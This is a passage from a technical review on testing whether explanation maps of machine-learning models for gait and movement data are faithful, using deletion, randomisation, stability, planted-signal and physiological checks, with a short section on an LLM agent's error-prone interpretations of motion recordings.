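With the correct map, the score halves after the first window. The poor map puts the windows in the order 0.3, 2.0, 0.1, 1.0, 0.6, and its curve is hardly lower than the random one. Without the random column, a reader might mistake the fall from 4.0 to 0 under the poor map for a success, although any order ends at 0.

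The random deletions should have the same shape as the deletions chosen from the map. If the map marks one block of 20 neighbouring points, the comparison should use random blocks of 20 neighbouring points, because deleting 20 scattered points would leave 20 spikes in the curve, and the spikes alone could change the model's output. The ranking should also keep the sign of the scores. Deleting evidence against the diagnosis raises the output, so a ranking by absolute value mixes deletions that raise the output with deletions that lower it.

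*TIC-XNet* (2026) applies a test of this kind to a model that detects tics, which are sudden involuntary movements or sounds, in recordings of children. The researchers masked the top 10%, 25% and 50% of the moments that the model marked as evidence and measured the change in the predicted probability. They interpret a larger fall as stronger "causal relevance". This interpretation is fair if "causal" refers to the model's output, but the test provides no evidence about what causes the tic.

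### When a correct map fails

Redundancy can make a correct map fail the deletion test. In a second invented example, the model responds to a soft landing (*a*) or a weak push-off (*d*), whichever is stronger, and slightly to three other windows:

*f* = 3.4 max(*a*, *d*) + 0.3*b* + 0.2*c* + 0.1*e*.

All five values are 1 for this patient and 0 after replacement, so the score is again 4.0. The Shapley values are 1.7 each for landing and push-off, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the rest. They are a reasonable description of the model, but replacing the landing window leaves the score at 4.0 because the push-off still supplies the full 3.4. After one step, the correct map therefore does worse than replacing a window at random, which lowers the score to 3.88 on average.

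The result reverses after two steps. Replacing both top windows lowers the score to 0.6, while replacing two random windows lowers it only to 3.42 on average. Researchers should therefore look at the whole deletion curve rather than a single step. They can also keep only the highest-ranked window and replace the others. Here the landing window alone preserves 3.4 of the 4.0 points, which shows in one step that it is sufficient.

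A bad map can also pass the test. If a gap in a certain place changes the model's output sharply, a map that marks that place will score well even if the model doesn't use it in ordinary steps. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Post-hoc Interpretability Methods in Time-Series Classification*, reduced this problem by training their networks on signals with random stretches already replaced, so that the networks had been trained on gaps like those in the test.

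The value that replaces the deleted data also matters. *Explainable AI for gait speed analysis from multimodal data fusion* pads shorter trials with zeros, so setting the end of a slow walk to zero makes it look like a short, fast one. The model's output may then change because the trial seems shorter, regardless of what the deleted part contained.

That study also removes highly relevant inputs to check how robust the model is. A model that stays accurate without them may be robust, especially with 52 markers that largely move together, but it would also stay accurate if LRP had marked the wrong inputs. Removing the same number of random markers helps distinguish these cases, because removing wrongly marked inputs should reduce accuracy no more than removing random ones.

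### Deleting and training again

Researchers can avoid showing the model strange inputs by removing the marked values from every recording and training a new model on what remains. However, this tests something different, because the new model can use information that the old one ignored.

If the forces at 20% and 21% of stance are always equal and a model uses only the first, a correct map marks the force at 20%. When a researcher deletes that value and retrains, the new model uses the force at 21% and is just as accurate. The unchanged accuracy shows that the data contain the information twice, but it is not evidence against the map. The same will happen with almost any single point on a smooth movement curve, so retraining is informative only when whole phases or whole signals are removed. Slijepcevic and colleagues, for example, retrained their GaitRec models without the horizontal forces.

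Retraining can also leak the diagnosis. If the researcher deletes each person's own highest-scored points, the gaps may fall in different places in patients and healthy people, and the new model can learn to tell the two groups apart by the gaps. Deleting the same positions in everyone prevents this.

Lan, Lempereur and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative comparison of explainable AI methods for interpreting deep learning–based classification*, found that networks diagnosing childhood gait disorders could become more accurate when given only some of the features that explanation methods had marked as critical. This result is useful for building a better model, but it is ambiguous evidence about the original one. If the other features made the original model worse, it must have been using them, so a faithful explanation should have assigned them some importance.

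### Randomising the weights or the diagnoses

A map that describes what a network has learned should change when the learning is undone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of this on images. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. The second trained a network on shuffled labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals backward, produced nearly the same maps for a random network as for a trained one, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector. Clark and colleagues found a similar resemblance for other methods, including two forms of LRP, in their 2026 watermark experiment.

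When gradient times input is applied to a force curve, part of any similarity between maps from trained and random networks comes from the formula, which multiplies each gradient by the force at that point. With random weights of equal typical size, a force of 1.1 body weights gets on average 11 times the absolute score of a force of 0.1. Maps from random networks will therefore be dark at both ends of stance and bright around the two peaks, as a clinician might expect from a good model. Because random weights give random signs, the test should compare signed scores as well as absolute ones.

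Each person in a movement dataset contributes several trials, so a researcher who shuffles the diagnoses should give all of a person's trials the same shuffled diagnosis. A large network can still fit the shuffled training data by recognising individuals, and its map then shows what distinguishes those people. If the map of the model trained on the true diagnoses looks the same, that model may also have learned to recognise people, or the method may be insensitive to what a model learns. Accuracy on new people helps to decide between these possibilities, because a model that has only memorised individuals will perform at chance level on them.

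Passing these tests is a low bar. A program that drew a new random map for every network would pass both.

### Repeating the analysis

Repeating the training shows whether a finding depends on one training run. The simplest way is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights, compute the maps for the same test recordings, and correlate them across runs. It helps to compare this correlation with the one between maps for different diagnoses. If maps of "knee disorder" from two training runs correlate at 0.5, and maps of "knee disorder" and "hip disorder" from one run correlate at 0.6, the difference between the two diagnoses is too unreliable to interpret.

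Unstable maps may each describe their own network correctly, because two networks can use different inputs. This is probably the case for the linear network with unstable relevance in *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*. Such a map can help find faults in one model but should not be used to support a claim about patients in general.

Because LIME's altered copies are random, Dibbern and colleagues call for checks of its stability, particularly for gait data with many inputs. Running LIME ten times on one recording is enough to see its explanations vary, and using more copies usually reduces the variation.

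In *Wearable Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Navakauskas and Dumpis (2025) trained 16,500 small networks to distinguish sit-ups, walking and stair climbing from a phone's acceleration and rotation signals. They used three architectures: an LSTM; a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, which is a simpler relative of the LSTM; and a finite impulse response network, which filters the recent signal without a recurrent memory. They trained 100 networks from different starting weights for each combination of architecture, window length and number of hidden units, which gave them an unusually good opportunity to measure variation between training runs.

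Navakauskas and Dumpis applied LRP only to the most accurate network of each architecture, reasoning that this would ensure stable maps. These three networks had accuracies of 98.8% (LSTM), 97.3% (GRU) and 95.7% (finite impulse response). The GRU network gave nearly half of its relevance to rotation about the phone's Y axis, while the other two spread theirs more evenly. Navakauskas and Dumpis attribute this difference to the architecture, but with only one network of each kind, chance differences between training runs could explain it equally well. The LRP rules also differed between architectures. Mapping the 99 other networks that had the same settings for each architecture would have shown how much of the difference was due to chance.

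All three networks gave the least relevance to acceleration along the Y axis. This agreement may come from how the researchers prepared the data. They rescaled each signal separately within each activity, which removes any difference between activities in the signal's average level and spread. If the phone's Y axis pointed in different directions during sit-ups and walking, the average acceleration would have clearly distinguished the two activities, but the rescaling would have erased that difference. The rescaling also requires knowing the activity beforehand. The researchers also divided the data at random instead of by person, and they cite work by Bragança and others in which SHAP rankings changed considerably between these two ways of splitting the data.

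Navakauskas and Dumpis also infer from the maps that the GRU network would tolerate faults better than the finite impulse response network. For sit-ups, each of the GRU network's ten hidden units received between 8% and 12% of the relevance, while a single unit in the other network received 26%. Switching off one unit at a time would test this prediction directly. They also expect the GRU network to tolerate lost sensor signals better, but the maps suggest the opposite because it depends so heavily on one signal.

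Small changes to the recording offer another test of stability. *From Movements to Metrics* evaluates maps of skeleton recordings by moving the joints only within the error tolerance of the motion-tracking system. This is a sensible limit, because a map that changes under such small movements would also change between two measurements of the same step. The researchers behind *TIC-XNet* shift recordings in time or add noise and compare the maps using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the two maps, each scaled to add up to 1, and *M* is their average, the divergence is

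½ Σᵢ *P*ᵢ ln(*P*ᵢ/*M*ᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ ln(*Q*ᵢ/*M*ᵢ).

The measure is 0 for identical maps and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for maps with no overlap. It ignores distance, so if all the weight is on one time point, moving it to the next gives 0.69, the same as moving it to the other end of the recording. When a researcher shifts a recording, a correct map should shift with it, so the map has to be moved back before the comparison.

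### Comparing methods on one model

When several methods mark the same place, their agreement is stronger evidence if the methods work differently and were unlikely to agree by chance. In many networks, LRP with its basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, so agreement between those two adds no evidence there.

Maps of movement curves often agree by chance because they tend to mark long stretches. Two windows that each cover 20% of stance, placed independently and at random, overlap at least partly in 44% of cases. A fair comparison needs both the measured agreement and an estimate of the agreement expected by chance. One way to estimate chance agreement is to shift one map along the time axis by random amounts and recalculate the agreement each time.

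Fuentes-Jiménez and colleagues applied saliency maps, Grad-CAM and Shapley values to the convolutional network that detected painful knee conditions in runners. They report that the three methods produce consistent maps, but they judged this by eye and give no measure of agreement. For the two conditions combined, all three maps highlight the joints of the left leg between 20% and 40% of stance.

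Part of the apparent agreement comes from the colours. The researchers count a region as consistent if it is blue in all three maps, which means low saliency, a low Grad-CAM value and a negative Shapley value. But low saliency and a negative Shapley value are different findings about the network. Low saliency means that small changes in the region hardly affect the output, while a negative Shapley value means that the region counts as evidence against an injury, possibly strong evidence.

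The maps are also averages over the injured runners in one of five test sets, so they don't show how much the result varies between training runs or runners. And they leave out the healthy runners whom the network wrongly flagged. In the network's most accurate version for patellofemoral pain, only 41.3% of the runners it flagged had the condition. Finding out what triggers the network would require examining its false alarms too.

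The same figures give reason to doubt the network's lead over simpler models. Its precision of 41.3%, recall (the share of injured runners detected) of 90.3% and accuracy of 77.9% are consistent only if about one test recording in six came from an injured runner. A model that always answered "healthy" would then have had an accuracy above 80%. The figures for the linear SVM imply an even split between injured and healthy runners, so its accuracy of 71.7% is not directly comparable with the network's. The network may still be better, since it detected more of the injured runners without flagging a clearly larger share of the healthy ones.

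Lan and colleagues quantitatively compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLift and sequential feature selection on several network architectures and three data sets of gait disorders, where diagnostic accuracy ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. DeepLift compares each unit's value with its value for a reference input and passes the differences back through the layers. They found integrated gradients the most suitable method. The field needs comparisons like this, but the result may not hold for other networks or data. Sequential feature selection also measures something different from the other three, because it usually trains new models as it adds or removes features.

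### Planting a known signal

A researcher who changes the curves in a known place can compare the map with the right answer. For example, they could choose half of a group of healthy walkers at random and lower their second force peak by reducing the force by up to 0.1 body weights between 70% and 80% of stance, with the change tapering smoothly at both ends. Before looking at the maps, they should check that the trained model can tell changed curves from unchanged ones in new people, because a map can't be expected to show a difference that the model hasn't learned.

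AUROC can measure how well the map identifies the changed points. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen changed point has a higher score than an unchanged one, with ties counted as half. Suppose 11 of 101 points have changed and a map marks exactly 11 points, all equally strongly. If it marks the right ones, the AUROC is 1. If it marks a block that starts five points too late, the AUROC is 0.74, and if it misses all the changed points, the AUROC is 0.44. A clinician might accept a map that is late by 5% of stance, so the distance between the marked and true locations is also worth reporting.

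Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) did this on a large scale in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They created artificial signals in which only some inputs were informative, and only for part of the time, and compared many combinations of network and attribution method. In general, the maps did not reliably identify which input mattered at which moment, mainly because the methods mixed up time and input. Results improved substantially when the researchers scored the moments first and then the inputs within each moment. A movement map that marks "knee flexion at 40% of stance" identifies both a joint and a time, so researchers should test the two separately.

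Turbé and colleagues also built artificial data with known informative features and adjustable difficulty, which matters because a method that finds a single lowered peak may still fail when the model has to compare two peaks. A useful set of planted changes for gait would include a lower peak, a later peak of the same height, a change that appears in both legs, and a difference between the legs that can't be seen in either leg alone. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) provides artificial time series for such tests, but real curves with a planted change preserve the overlap between neighbouring points that makes movement data difficult.

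An easier test, which needs no artificial data, is to run LIME or SHAP on a linear model of the same recordings and compare the result with each input's exact contribution to the model's output. In the hip-replacement study by Dindorf, Teufl and colleagues, this would have shown how far LIME can be trusted with 2,100 inputs. A method that fails on a linear model is unlikely to do better on a neural network, but one that succeeds may still fail on a neural network.

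### Interpretations written by language-model agents

*BiomechAgent* (Cotton and Leonard, 2026) describes an AI agent that answers clinicians' questions about motion recordings. A language model writes a program, runs it on the joint angles, looks at the resulting plots and writes an answer. Cotton and Leonard tested it on 310 questions whose answers they could check against clinical records, an instrumented walkway and other data that the agent could not see.

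| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Producing a requested plot | 48 of 50 |
| Interpreting a plot | 33 of 50 |
| Telling which of two people had a stroke or similar diagnosis | 9 of 12 |
| Naming the side affected by a stroke | 2 of 9 |
| Comparing two people's risk of falling | 9 of 20 |
| Counting steps | 0 of 8, or 6 of 8 with a specialised tool |

The agent could nearly always draw the right curve but often misread it. It gave two correct answers out of nine for the affected side, which is no better than guessing. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to what an agent can do now, but the same kinds of error are still worth checking for.

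In one case, Cotton and Leonard asked the agent which of two people had had a stroke. It based its answer on walking speed and chose the wrong person. Its explanation would have sounded reasonable to many clinicians, since people often walk slowly after a stroke. Cotton and Leonard then told it to compare the left and right ranges of motion and treat a difference above 15% as a sign of stroke. It found differences of 17% at the hip and 53% at the knee and chose correctly, but much of the reasoning had come from their instructions.

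For some tasks, another language model graded the answers, with instructions to give a well-reasoned wrong answer more credit than a lucky guess. This is reasonable for judging analytical skill, but it partly rewards plausibility. Cotton and Leonard also note that the agent will perform a different analysis the next time someone asks the same question.

A written interpretation can therefore go through the same tests as a map. First, someone reruns the agent's program to check the text's claims about the data, for example that the left knee moves 53% less than the right. Asking the same question several times shows how much the answer depends on chance. The clinician can also change the recording to test what the answer depends on. If the agent names the left side as affected because of asymmetric motion, swapping the left and right signals should make it name the right side. If the agent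 is explaining another model's prediction, for example by attributing the label "patient" to a weak push-off, someone has to restore a normal push-off in the input and check whether that model's score falls.

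## Testing an explanation against known physiology

A map can pass all these tests even if the inputs the model relies on have nothing to do with the disorder. Researchers usually check for this by comparing the map with what they already know about the body. Such a comparison is strong evidence only if a wrong map would probably fail it. Suppose half of all maps are right, meaning that they mark places where the disorder changes the movement. If experts approve 80% of the right maps and 60% of the wrong ones, their approval raises the chance that a map is right from 50% to 57%. Passing an experiment that 80% of the right maps pass, but only 10% of the wrong ones, would raise it to 89%.

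By this standard, the checks rank as follows.

| Check, from weak to strong | How a wrong map can still pass |
|---|---|
| An expert finds the map sensible | Experts can find a reason for most highlighted places once they have seen them |
| The map matches published signs of the disorder | Signs exist for most of the gait cycle |
| The map matches group differences found by SPM | The groups may differ almost everywhere, or differ in age or sex |
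| The map matches an independent measurement, such as EMG | Walking speed may affect both |
| The map recovers a cause that the experimenter imposed | The equipment may change the recording in other ways |

### Asking experts whether a map looks right

In *Trustworthy Visual Analytics in Clinical Gait Analysis*, Rind, Unglaube and colleagues (2022) record in detail how clinicians judge maps. They evaluated the Grad-CAM maps in gaitXplorer, whose convolutional network they had trained on data from 355 affected legs of 257 children with cerebral palsy. The network distinguished four walking patterns, including true equinus, in which the ankle points the foot downwards, and crouch gait, in which the knees stay bent.

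Two clinicians, with 29 and 7 years of experience in gait analysis, independently judged the maps for both legs of eight patients. Both clinicians found six maps plausible and eight suspicious, and they disagreed on the other two. The network had classified all eight left legs correctly, but four of those legs had suspicious maps, so a correct prediction did not guarantee a map that clinicians would accept.

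The clinicians were more bothered when a feature they expected to be relevant was not than when an unexpected feature was. For true equinus, they expected the ankle angle to stand out, but the network relied on the hip and knee, which separated true equinus from the other three patterns well enough. Clinicians look for the features that define a disorder, but a classifier can ignore these if other features separate its classes. Rind and colleagues suggest that experience with SPM, which marks every significant difference, may have encouraged the clinicians to expect the ankle angle to stand out.

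The clinicians approved all three maps for jump gait, another of the four patterns, although these highlighted much larger regions than the other maps. A map that highlights most of a recording will include whatever an expert expects to see, so experts who mainly penalise omissions will tend to approve it.

The maps were also coarse. The network's four layers reduced 1,414 input values to about 88 positions, each covering 31 neighbouring values, or nearly a third of a gait cycle. Because the researchers had joined 14 signals end to end, some positions combined the end of one signal with the start of the next. This makes it harder to tell whether a missing highlight is due to the network or to the mapping method. Both clinicians were co-authors who had helped design the program, which Rind and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

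A newer system from Milan has separate displays for clinicians and patients, but its developers have not yet evaluated it with either. Cabai, Matera and Gustafson (2026), in *From Motion Data to Meaning*, sort squats, lunges, step-downs and walks into clusters of similar movements. Their map highlights moments when a patient is far from the typical movement of the assigned cluster, and they present these as the moments that drive the assignment. However, the choice between clusters A and B depends roughly on

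Σₜ [*d*(*x*ₜ, *b*ₜ) − *d*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)],

where *d* is the distance between the patient's position *x*ₜ at moment *t* and the typical position in each cluster. If the patient's knee bends to 80° where both typical movements reach 60°, the map highlights that moment strongly, although it contributes nothing to the choice. The planned user study will measure usability and the agreement between clinicians and the system's classifications, neither of which would reveal this problem.

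Informal evaluation is common in other areas of healthcare too. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies, ten of them in rehabilitation. Most checks of explanations were descriptions, judgments of visual plausibility or feedback from a few clinicians. Few rehabilitation studies rigorously tested how explanations affect the people who use them.

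### A fairer test with experts

Asking experts to predict a model's output is more informative than asking whether they like its explanation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicted the output for a changed input. The tests used text and tabular data and gathered more than 2,100 responses. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them with this task.

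To test whether a map meant to explain a gait model's output helps clinicians understand the model, researchers could show clinicians a force curve that the model has labelled "patient" and give only some of them the map. The researchers would then raise the second force peak to a normal height and ask the clinicians to predict whether the label will change. If those with the map predict no more accurately than those without it, the map hasn't helped them understand the model, however sensible it looks.

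Experts can also judge plausibility more fairly than they did in the gaitXplorer study. The senior clinician there already had a useful habit of ignoring the colours at first, deciding on the walking pattern, and only then comparing the relevance with that decision. A formal version could work like this:

1. Before anyone sees a map, experts who did not build the model write down which parts of the curve should matter and in which direction, for example "lower vertical force at push-off". They need to know which classes the model separates, because the useful signs depend on the alternatives.
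2. For each patient, the researchers prepare four maps: the real one, one from a model trained on shuffled diagnoses, one for a different diagnosis, and the real one shifted by a quarter of stance. All four highlight the same share of the curve.
3. Each expert chooses the map that best fits the diagnosis, without knowing how the maps were made or what the other experts chose.

With 20 patients, guessing gives five correct choices on average, and the probability of nine or more is about 4%. If the experts choose the shuffled-diagnosis map as often as the real one, their approval of the real one is not evidence. If they reliably choose the real one, it contains something they recognise as typical of the diagnosis, but only experiments on the model can show that the model uses it.

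### Matching published signs

Comparing a map with the literature is less subjective than asking for an opinion, because the publications predate the map. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models for Age Classification in Human Gait Analysis*, Slijepcevic, Horst and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for healthy people walking barefoot. A convolutional network used their ground reaction forces to classify them as young (20–39), middle-aged (40–64) or older (65–79) adults. Its accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 37.3% for always choosing the most common group.

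| What LRP marked | For which group | Earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Second peak of the vertical and fore-aft forces | Young | Supports it |
| First peak of the vertical force | Middle-aged | Does not support it |
| Rise to the first vertical peak | Older | Had not investigated it |
| Rise to the second vertical peak | Middle-aged | Had not investigated it |
| Parts of the sideways force | Middle-aged and older | Had not investigated them |

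The only region that conflicts with earlier research belongs to the middle-aged group. The network had difficulty recognising this group, so an explanation of its unreliable predictions is weak evidence against that research. The gaps in the last three rows are unsurprising, since researchers long tested only preselected measures such as peaks and could not have found signs outside them.

A published sign of abnormal movement also has a direction, such as a force that is lower than normal, but many maps do not show it. *GaitScreen* describes a model that screens orthopaedic patients for abnormal walking using ground reaction forces. The vertical force in late stance had the highest mean absolute SHAP values, which would fit a weak push-off. But absolute values do not show whether a low or a high force counted as abnormal. The researchers claim only that the fitted model relies on this force,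 which is all the evidence supports.

### Comparing relevance with group differences

SPM makes the comparison quantitative. In their earlier study of patients, Slijepcevic and colleagues applied LRP to the linear SVM, multilayer perceptron and convolutional network they had trained on the GaitRec subset. They then used SPM to compare the same patients and controls along the six force curves.

The researchers converted each *t* value from SPM into an effect size,

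*r* = √(*t*² / (*t*² + *df*)),

where *df*, the degrees of freedom, is close to the number of independent observations. For example, *t* = 5 with 192 degrees of freedom gives *r* = 0.34. For each point they also added up the absolute relevance for both classes. The correlation between the two curves was 0.73 when each force signal had been rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and 0.61 with the original values. The squares of these correlations are 0.53 and 0.37, so even with rescaling the effect sizes account for only about half of the variation in relevance. Some of the correlation may also be due to chance, which the researchers could have estimated by shifting one curve in time, as with two maps.

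Rescaling changed the maps far more than the accuracy. With the original values, nearly all the relevance was in the vertical force, especially on the affected side, but after rescaling, large parts of both horizontal forces were relevant too. The table gives the range across the three models for accuracy (in percent) and for the change in accuracy (in percentage points) after the researchers replaced the horizontal forces with zeros and retrained the models.

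| Controls compared with | Most common class | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rescaled | Change without horizontal forces, original | Change without horizontal forces, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 68.0 | 87.8 to 88.6 | 88.0 to 88.8 | −1.0 to −0.5 | −2.0 to −0.3 |
| Hip patients | 62.6 | 85.1 to 86.6 | 85.5 to 87.1 | −2.1 to −0.8 | −3.7 to −0.3 |
| Knee patients | 54.4 | 84.8 to 86.1 | 85.9 to 88.5 | −2.1 to −1.8 | −5.0 to −2.9 |
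| Ankle patients | 59.0 | 88.3 to 89.1 | 86.5 to 87.6 | −2.1 to −1.6 | +0.5 to +1.2 |

Scaling affects how readily a linear SVM can use each input, because training penalises the square of each of the model's weights. Suppose the vertical force spans 1.2 body weights and the sideways force 0.2. Rescaling both to the same range multiplies the vertical force by about 1.7 and the sideways force by 10. The model's weight on the sideways force can then be a tenth as large for the same effect, which reduces its penalty by a factor of 100, compared with about 3 for the vertical force. Neural networks show a similar effect because their weights change more slowly during training when the inputs are small.

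Removing the horizontal forces never reduced accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Slijepcevic and colleagues conclude that the relevant regions are partly redundant. But accuracy varied by about 5 to 10 points between the ten test sets, so the comparison could easily miss a real loss of two points. The horizontal forces probably help a little, since accuracy fell without them in 21 of the 24 combinations of task, model and scaling, although these results are not independent of each other.

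The researchers recommend rescaling, partly because the rescaled maps agree better with SPM and with clinical expectations. These maps also give a fuller picture of how the groups differ. Rescaling may well be sensible, but neither advantage shows that the rescaled maps are more faithful to their models. The models trained on the original values were about as accurate, so their maps may correctly describe models that mostly use the vertical force.

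Some of the new relevance may also come from the LRP formula. For the SVM and the perceptron, the LRP rule used in the study gives almost the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. Without rescaling, the vertical force is near zero at the very start and end of stance, so its relevance is too. Rescaling changes those force values to almost −1, among the largest in size. With rescaled inputs, both models had their highest vertical-force relevance in the first and last 5% of stance. The convolutional network did not, but the researchers had used the flat rule at its input layer, and that rule does not take the size of the inputs into account. They suggest that instability and measurement noise explain the difference between models. Applying the same rule to all three would show whether the rule is responsible.

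A clinical expert with more than ten years of experience also interpreted the rescaled maps. The expert linked relevance in the hip patients to cautious loading of the leg, in the knee patients to reduced knee flexibility, and in the ankle patients to changes just before the foot leaves the ground. The expert also considered it clinically meaningful that, across the tasks, vertical-force relevance lay mainly in the loading response, mid stance and terminal stance. But these three phases cover about 80% of stance, so most maps would show relevance mainly there.

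The joint-specific interpretations are also hard to reconcile with the models' performance. When the researchers trained models to tell hip, knee and ankle patients apart, accuracy was between 45.9% and 51.8%, compared with 39.4% for always choosing the most common group. They left these weak models out of the LRP analysis. But if each disorder had a clear and distinct effect on the forces, the models should have separated the three groups more accurately. The differences between the three maps may partly reflect chance or other differences between the patient groups.

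The patient group also had a higher proportion of men (104 of 132, or 79%) than the control group (28 of 62, or 45%). If men and women load their legs differently, SPM and the models could both be detecting that difference, and their agreement would then not be evidence about the disorders.

### What SPM misses

SPM, as used here, tests whether the group averages differ at each point. Suppose the first force peak is 1.1 body weights in every healthy person, 0.9 in half of the patients and 1.3 in the other half. Both groups average 1.1, so SPM finds no difference, but a decision tree with two thresholds classifies everyone correctly. A map that marks the first peak as relevant is therefore correct, even though SPM shows no difference there.

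SPM also misses inputs that help only in combination, as in the earlier examples of asymmetry between the legs and of walking speed as a suppressor variable. It can also miss differences that are too small to be significant separately. Suppose nine unrelated measures each differ between two groups by 0.2 standard deviations. With 50 people in each group, each measure has only about a one-in-six chance of reaching significance. One measure alone classifies 54% of people correctly. Combined, the nine differ by 0.2 × √9 = 0.6 standard deviations, which allows an accuracy of about 62%.

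*Classification of Hemiplegic Gait and Mimicked Hemiplegic Gait* includes a test of whether measures that do not differ significantly between two groups can still help tell them apart. The researchers compared stroke patients who had weakness on one side with healthy people imitating them. They trained three classifiers on only the nine measures that did not differ significantly, such as walking speed and step width. If such a classifier does better than chance on new people, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that an input is irrelevant.

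SPM can also be too lenient in large samples. With 62 controls and 132 patients, and a threshold of, say, *t* = 3.5, the group averages must differ by 0.54 standard deviations to count as significant. With ten times as many people, a difference of 0.17 is enough. Most of the curve may then be significant, and almost any map would match. Comparing relevance with effect sizes, as Slijepcevic and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Each person should also enter the test only once, as the average of their trials, because steps by the same person are not independent.

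A model need not use every difference, so a region that is significant in SPM but has no relevance does not indicate a fault. Relevance in a region where SPM shows no significant difference is worth investigating, because it may reflect an interaction, a suppressor variable or an error.

### Using an independent measurement

Researchers can test an explanation more strictly against a measurement that was neither an input to the model nor calculated from one. Suppose a model receives only force curves, and its explanation highlights a weak push-off in people with ankle disorders. Researchers could check this interpretation against EMG recordings of the calf muscles from the same walks. Before looking at the recordings, they would predict that patients with the most relevance at push-off have the least calf activity. They would then test the prediction among people who walk at similar speeds,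 because slow walking reduces both push-off force and calf activity.

Inverse dynamics calculates joint moments from the ground reaction force, so the moments are not fully independent of it. Agreement between a force-based map and the ankle moment is therefore partly a result of that calculation.

Muscle forces from simulation software are an even weaker reference, because a map that agrees with them is agreeing with another model's output, not with a measurement. *Real-Time Musculoskeletal Surrogates for Pediatric Cerebral Palsy* (2026) stresses that nobody observes muscle force directly. Several muscles cross each joint, so many combinations of forces produce the same moment, and the software's assumptions determine which one it reports. In this pilot study of children's walking, varying the input parameters was not enough to give reliable uncertainty estimates.

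### Imposing a known cause

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by changing the movement themselves. Aghababa and Andrysek came close to doing this with their two prosthetic knees. All 21 participants walked with both knees in separate sessions, so age, sex and body size were the same in the two classes. SHAP ranked maximum bending of the prosthetic knee and the symmetry of knee bending highest in all four models. One of the knees has a mechanism that limits how far the heel rises by better controlling the swinging lower leg. Bending below about 73° shifted the random forest's prediction towards this knee, as expected from the mechanism.

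The design has two weaknesses. The researchers divided the recordings at random, apparently not by person, so the models may have learned how particular participants walked with each knee. Any other difference between the two sessions could also have helped the models.

The known mechanism still helped to judge a disagreement between methods. Aghababa and Andrysek also used recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly removes the least important input and retrains the model. For logistic regression, it kept stride length, speed, cadence and three other measures, none of which describes knee bending. Speed equals stride length times cadence divided by 120, so a linear model can give these inputs large weights that mostly cancel out. The SHAP ranking agrees much better with how the knees move.

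Acted impairments can test an explanation against a known cause, though less strictly than imposed ones. Reddy, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying simulated gait impairments using privacy-preserving explainable artificial intelligence*, filmed 27 physical therapy students and teachers walking normally and imitating six disorders. The participants always acted one-sided disorders with the right leg. A boosted tree model using front and side views identified the type of walk in 86.5% of cases. In the front view, the sideways position of the right foot was more than three times as important as any other input, as expected from the right-sided acting. But the left index finger, little finger and wrist also ranked high.

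Reddy and colleagues suggest that the hands reflect compensation and balance, and they acknowledge that the importance of the right foot may partly reflect the study's design. Mirroring the videos would be a simple test. If the model relies on the right leg, it should do worse on mirrored videos of one-sided disorders but about as well on crouching, which affects both legs. Even a perfect result would have limited meaning for patients, because the actors imitated the appearance of a disorder without having its cause. The actors also knew the textbook signs, so a map that highlights those signs mostly confirms that they acted as instructed.

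### Braces and added mass

Nobody appears to have tested attribution maps using shoe lifts, braces or added mass, so the following designs are proposals. Thirty healthy people could walk at a fixed speed with a knee brace locked and unlocked, in random order. Half would wear it on the right leg and half on the left. The unlocked brace is needed because a model used to distinguish a locked brace from no brace could detect the brace's weight or markers it had displaced.

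Researchers would train a model to tell the two conditions apart and test it on people left out of the training. They would then compare each person's map with how that person's movement changed between conditions, which a study of patients and controls can't do. If one person changes mainly in the swing phase and another mainly at push-off, their maps should show that difference. The maps don't have to highlight everything that changed. If a map highlights something that didn't change, the researchers would need to run a deletion test, because the model might be using that input to cancel noise. The same experiment could use a shoe lift, with a flat insert of equal weight as the control.

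Added mass allows a more exact prediction. In steady walking, the total vertical force under both feet, averaged over a stride, equals the weight of the person and the load, so a 7 kg vest raises the average by 10% in a 70 kg person. If the researchers divide the forces by the person's own weight, the model can detect this increase in many parts of the curve, so a map that marks much of the curve would be right. If they divide by the total weight, the average stays the same, and the map should mark only changes in the curve's shape.

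### Simulated weakness

Few interventions in healthy people imitate a disease, and weakness in real patients rarely occurs alone. Computer simulations can change one property at a time. *Predicting gait adaptations due to ankle plantarflexor muscle weakness and contracture* (Ong, Geijtenbeek and colleagues, 2019) simulated weakness and shortening separately, in only the muscles that point the foot downwards. *Rapid predictive simulations with complex musculoskeletal models* reduced the strength of the hip or calf muscles by 50%, 75% and 90% at the same walking speed. This removes the speed difference that complicates most comparisons with patients.

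The output of these simulations could serve as training data with a known cause, although none of them was designed to test attribution. Researchers have applied attribution to simulated pinch grips by healthy and surgically altered wrists, and the results agreed with the literature. To do the same for walking, they would need to simulate many people with different body sizes and strengths and add measurement noise. Otherwise, a classifier could separate the groups using differences too small for any laboratory to measure.

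The expected map has to come from the simulated movement, because the effects of weakness can appear far from the weak muscle. Yuan, Androwis and Zhou (2026), in *Gait Asymmetry from Unilateral Weakness and Improvement With Ankle Assistance*, reduced the strength of the right leg's muscles to 75%, 50% and 25%. The asymmetry was greatest at the ankle, where an index that is zero for equal motion on both sides went from +6.4% at full strength to −47.1% at 25% strength. Load also shifted to the left leg. A map that marked the right ankle or the force under the left foot would be correct, but a clinician could not infer from it that only the ankle muscles were weak.

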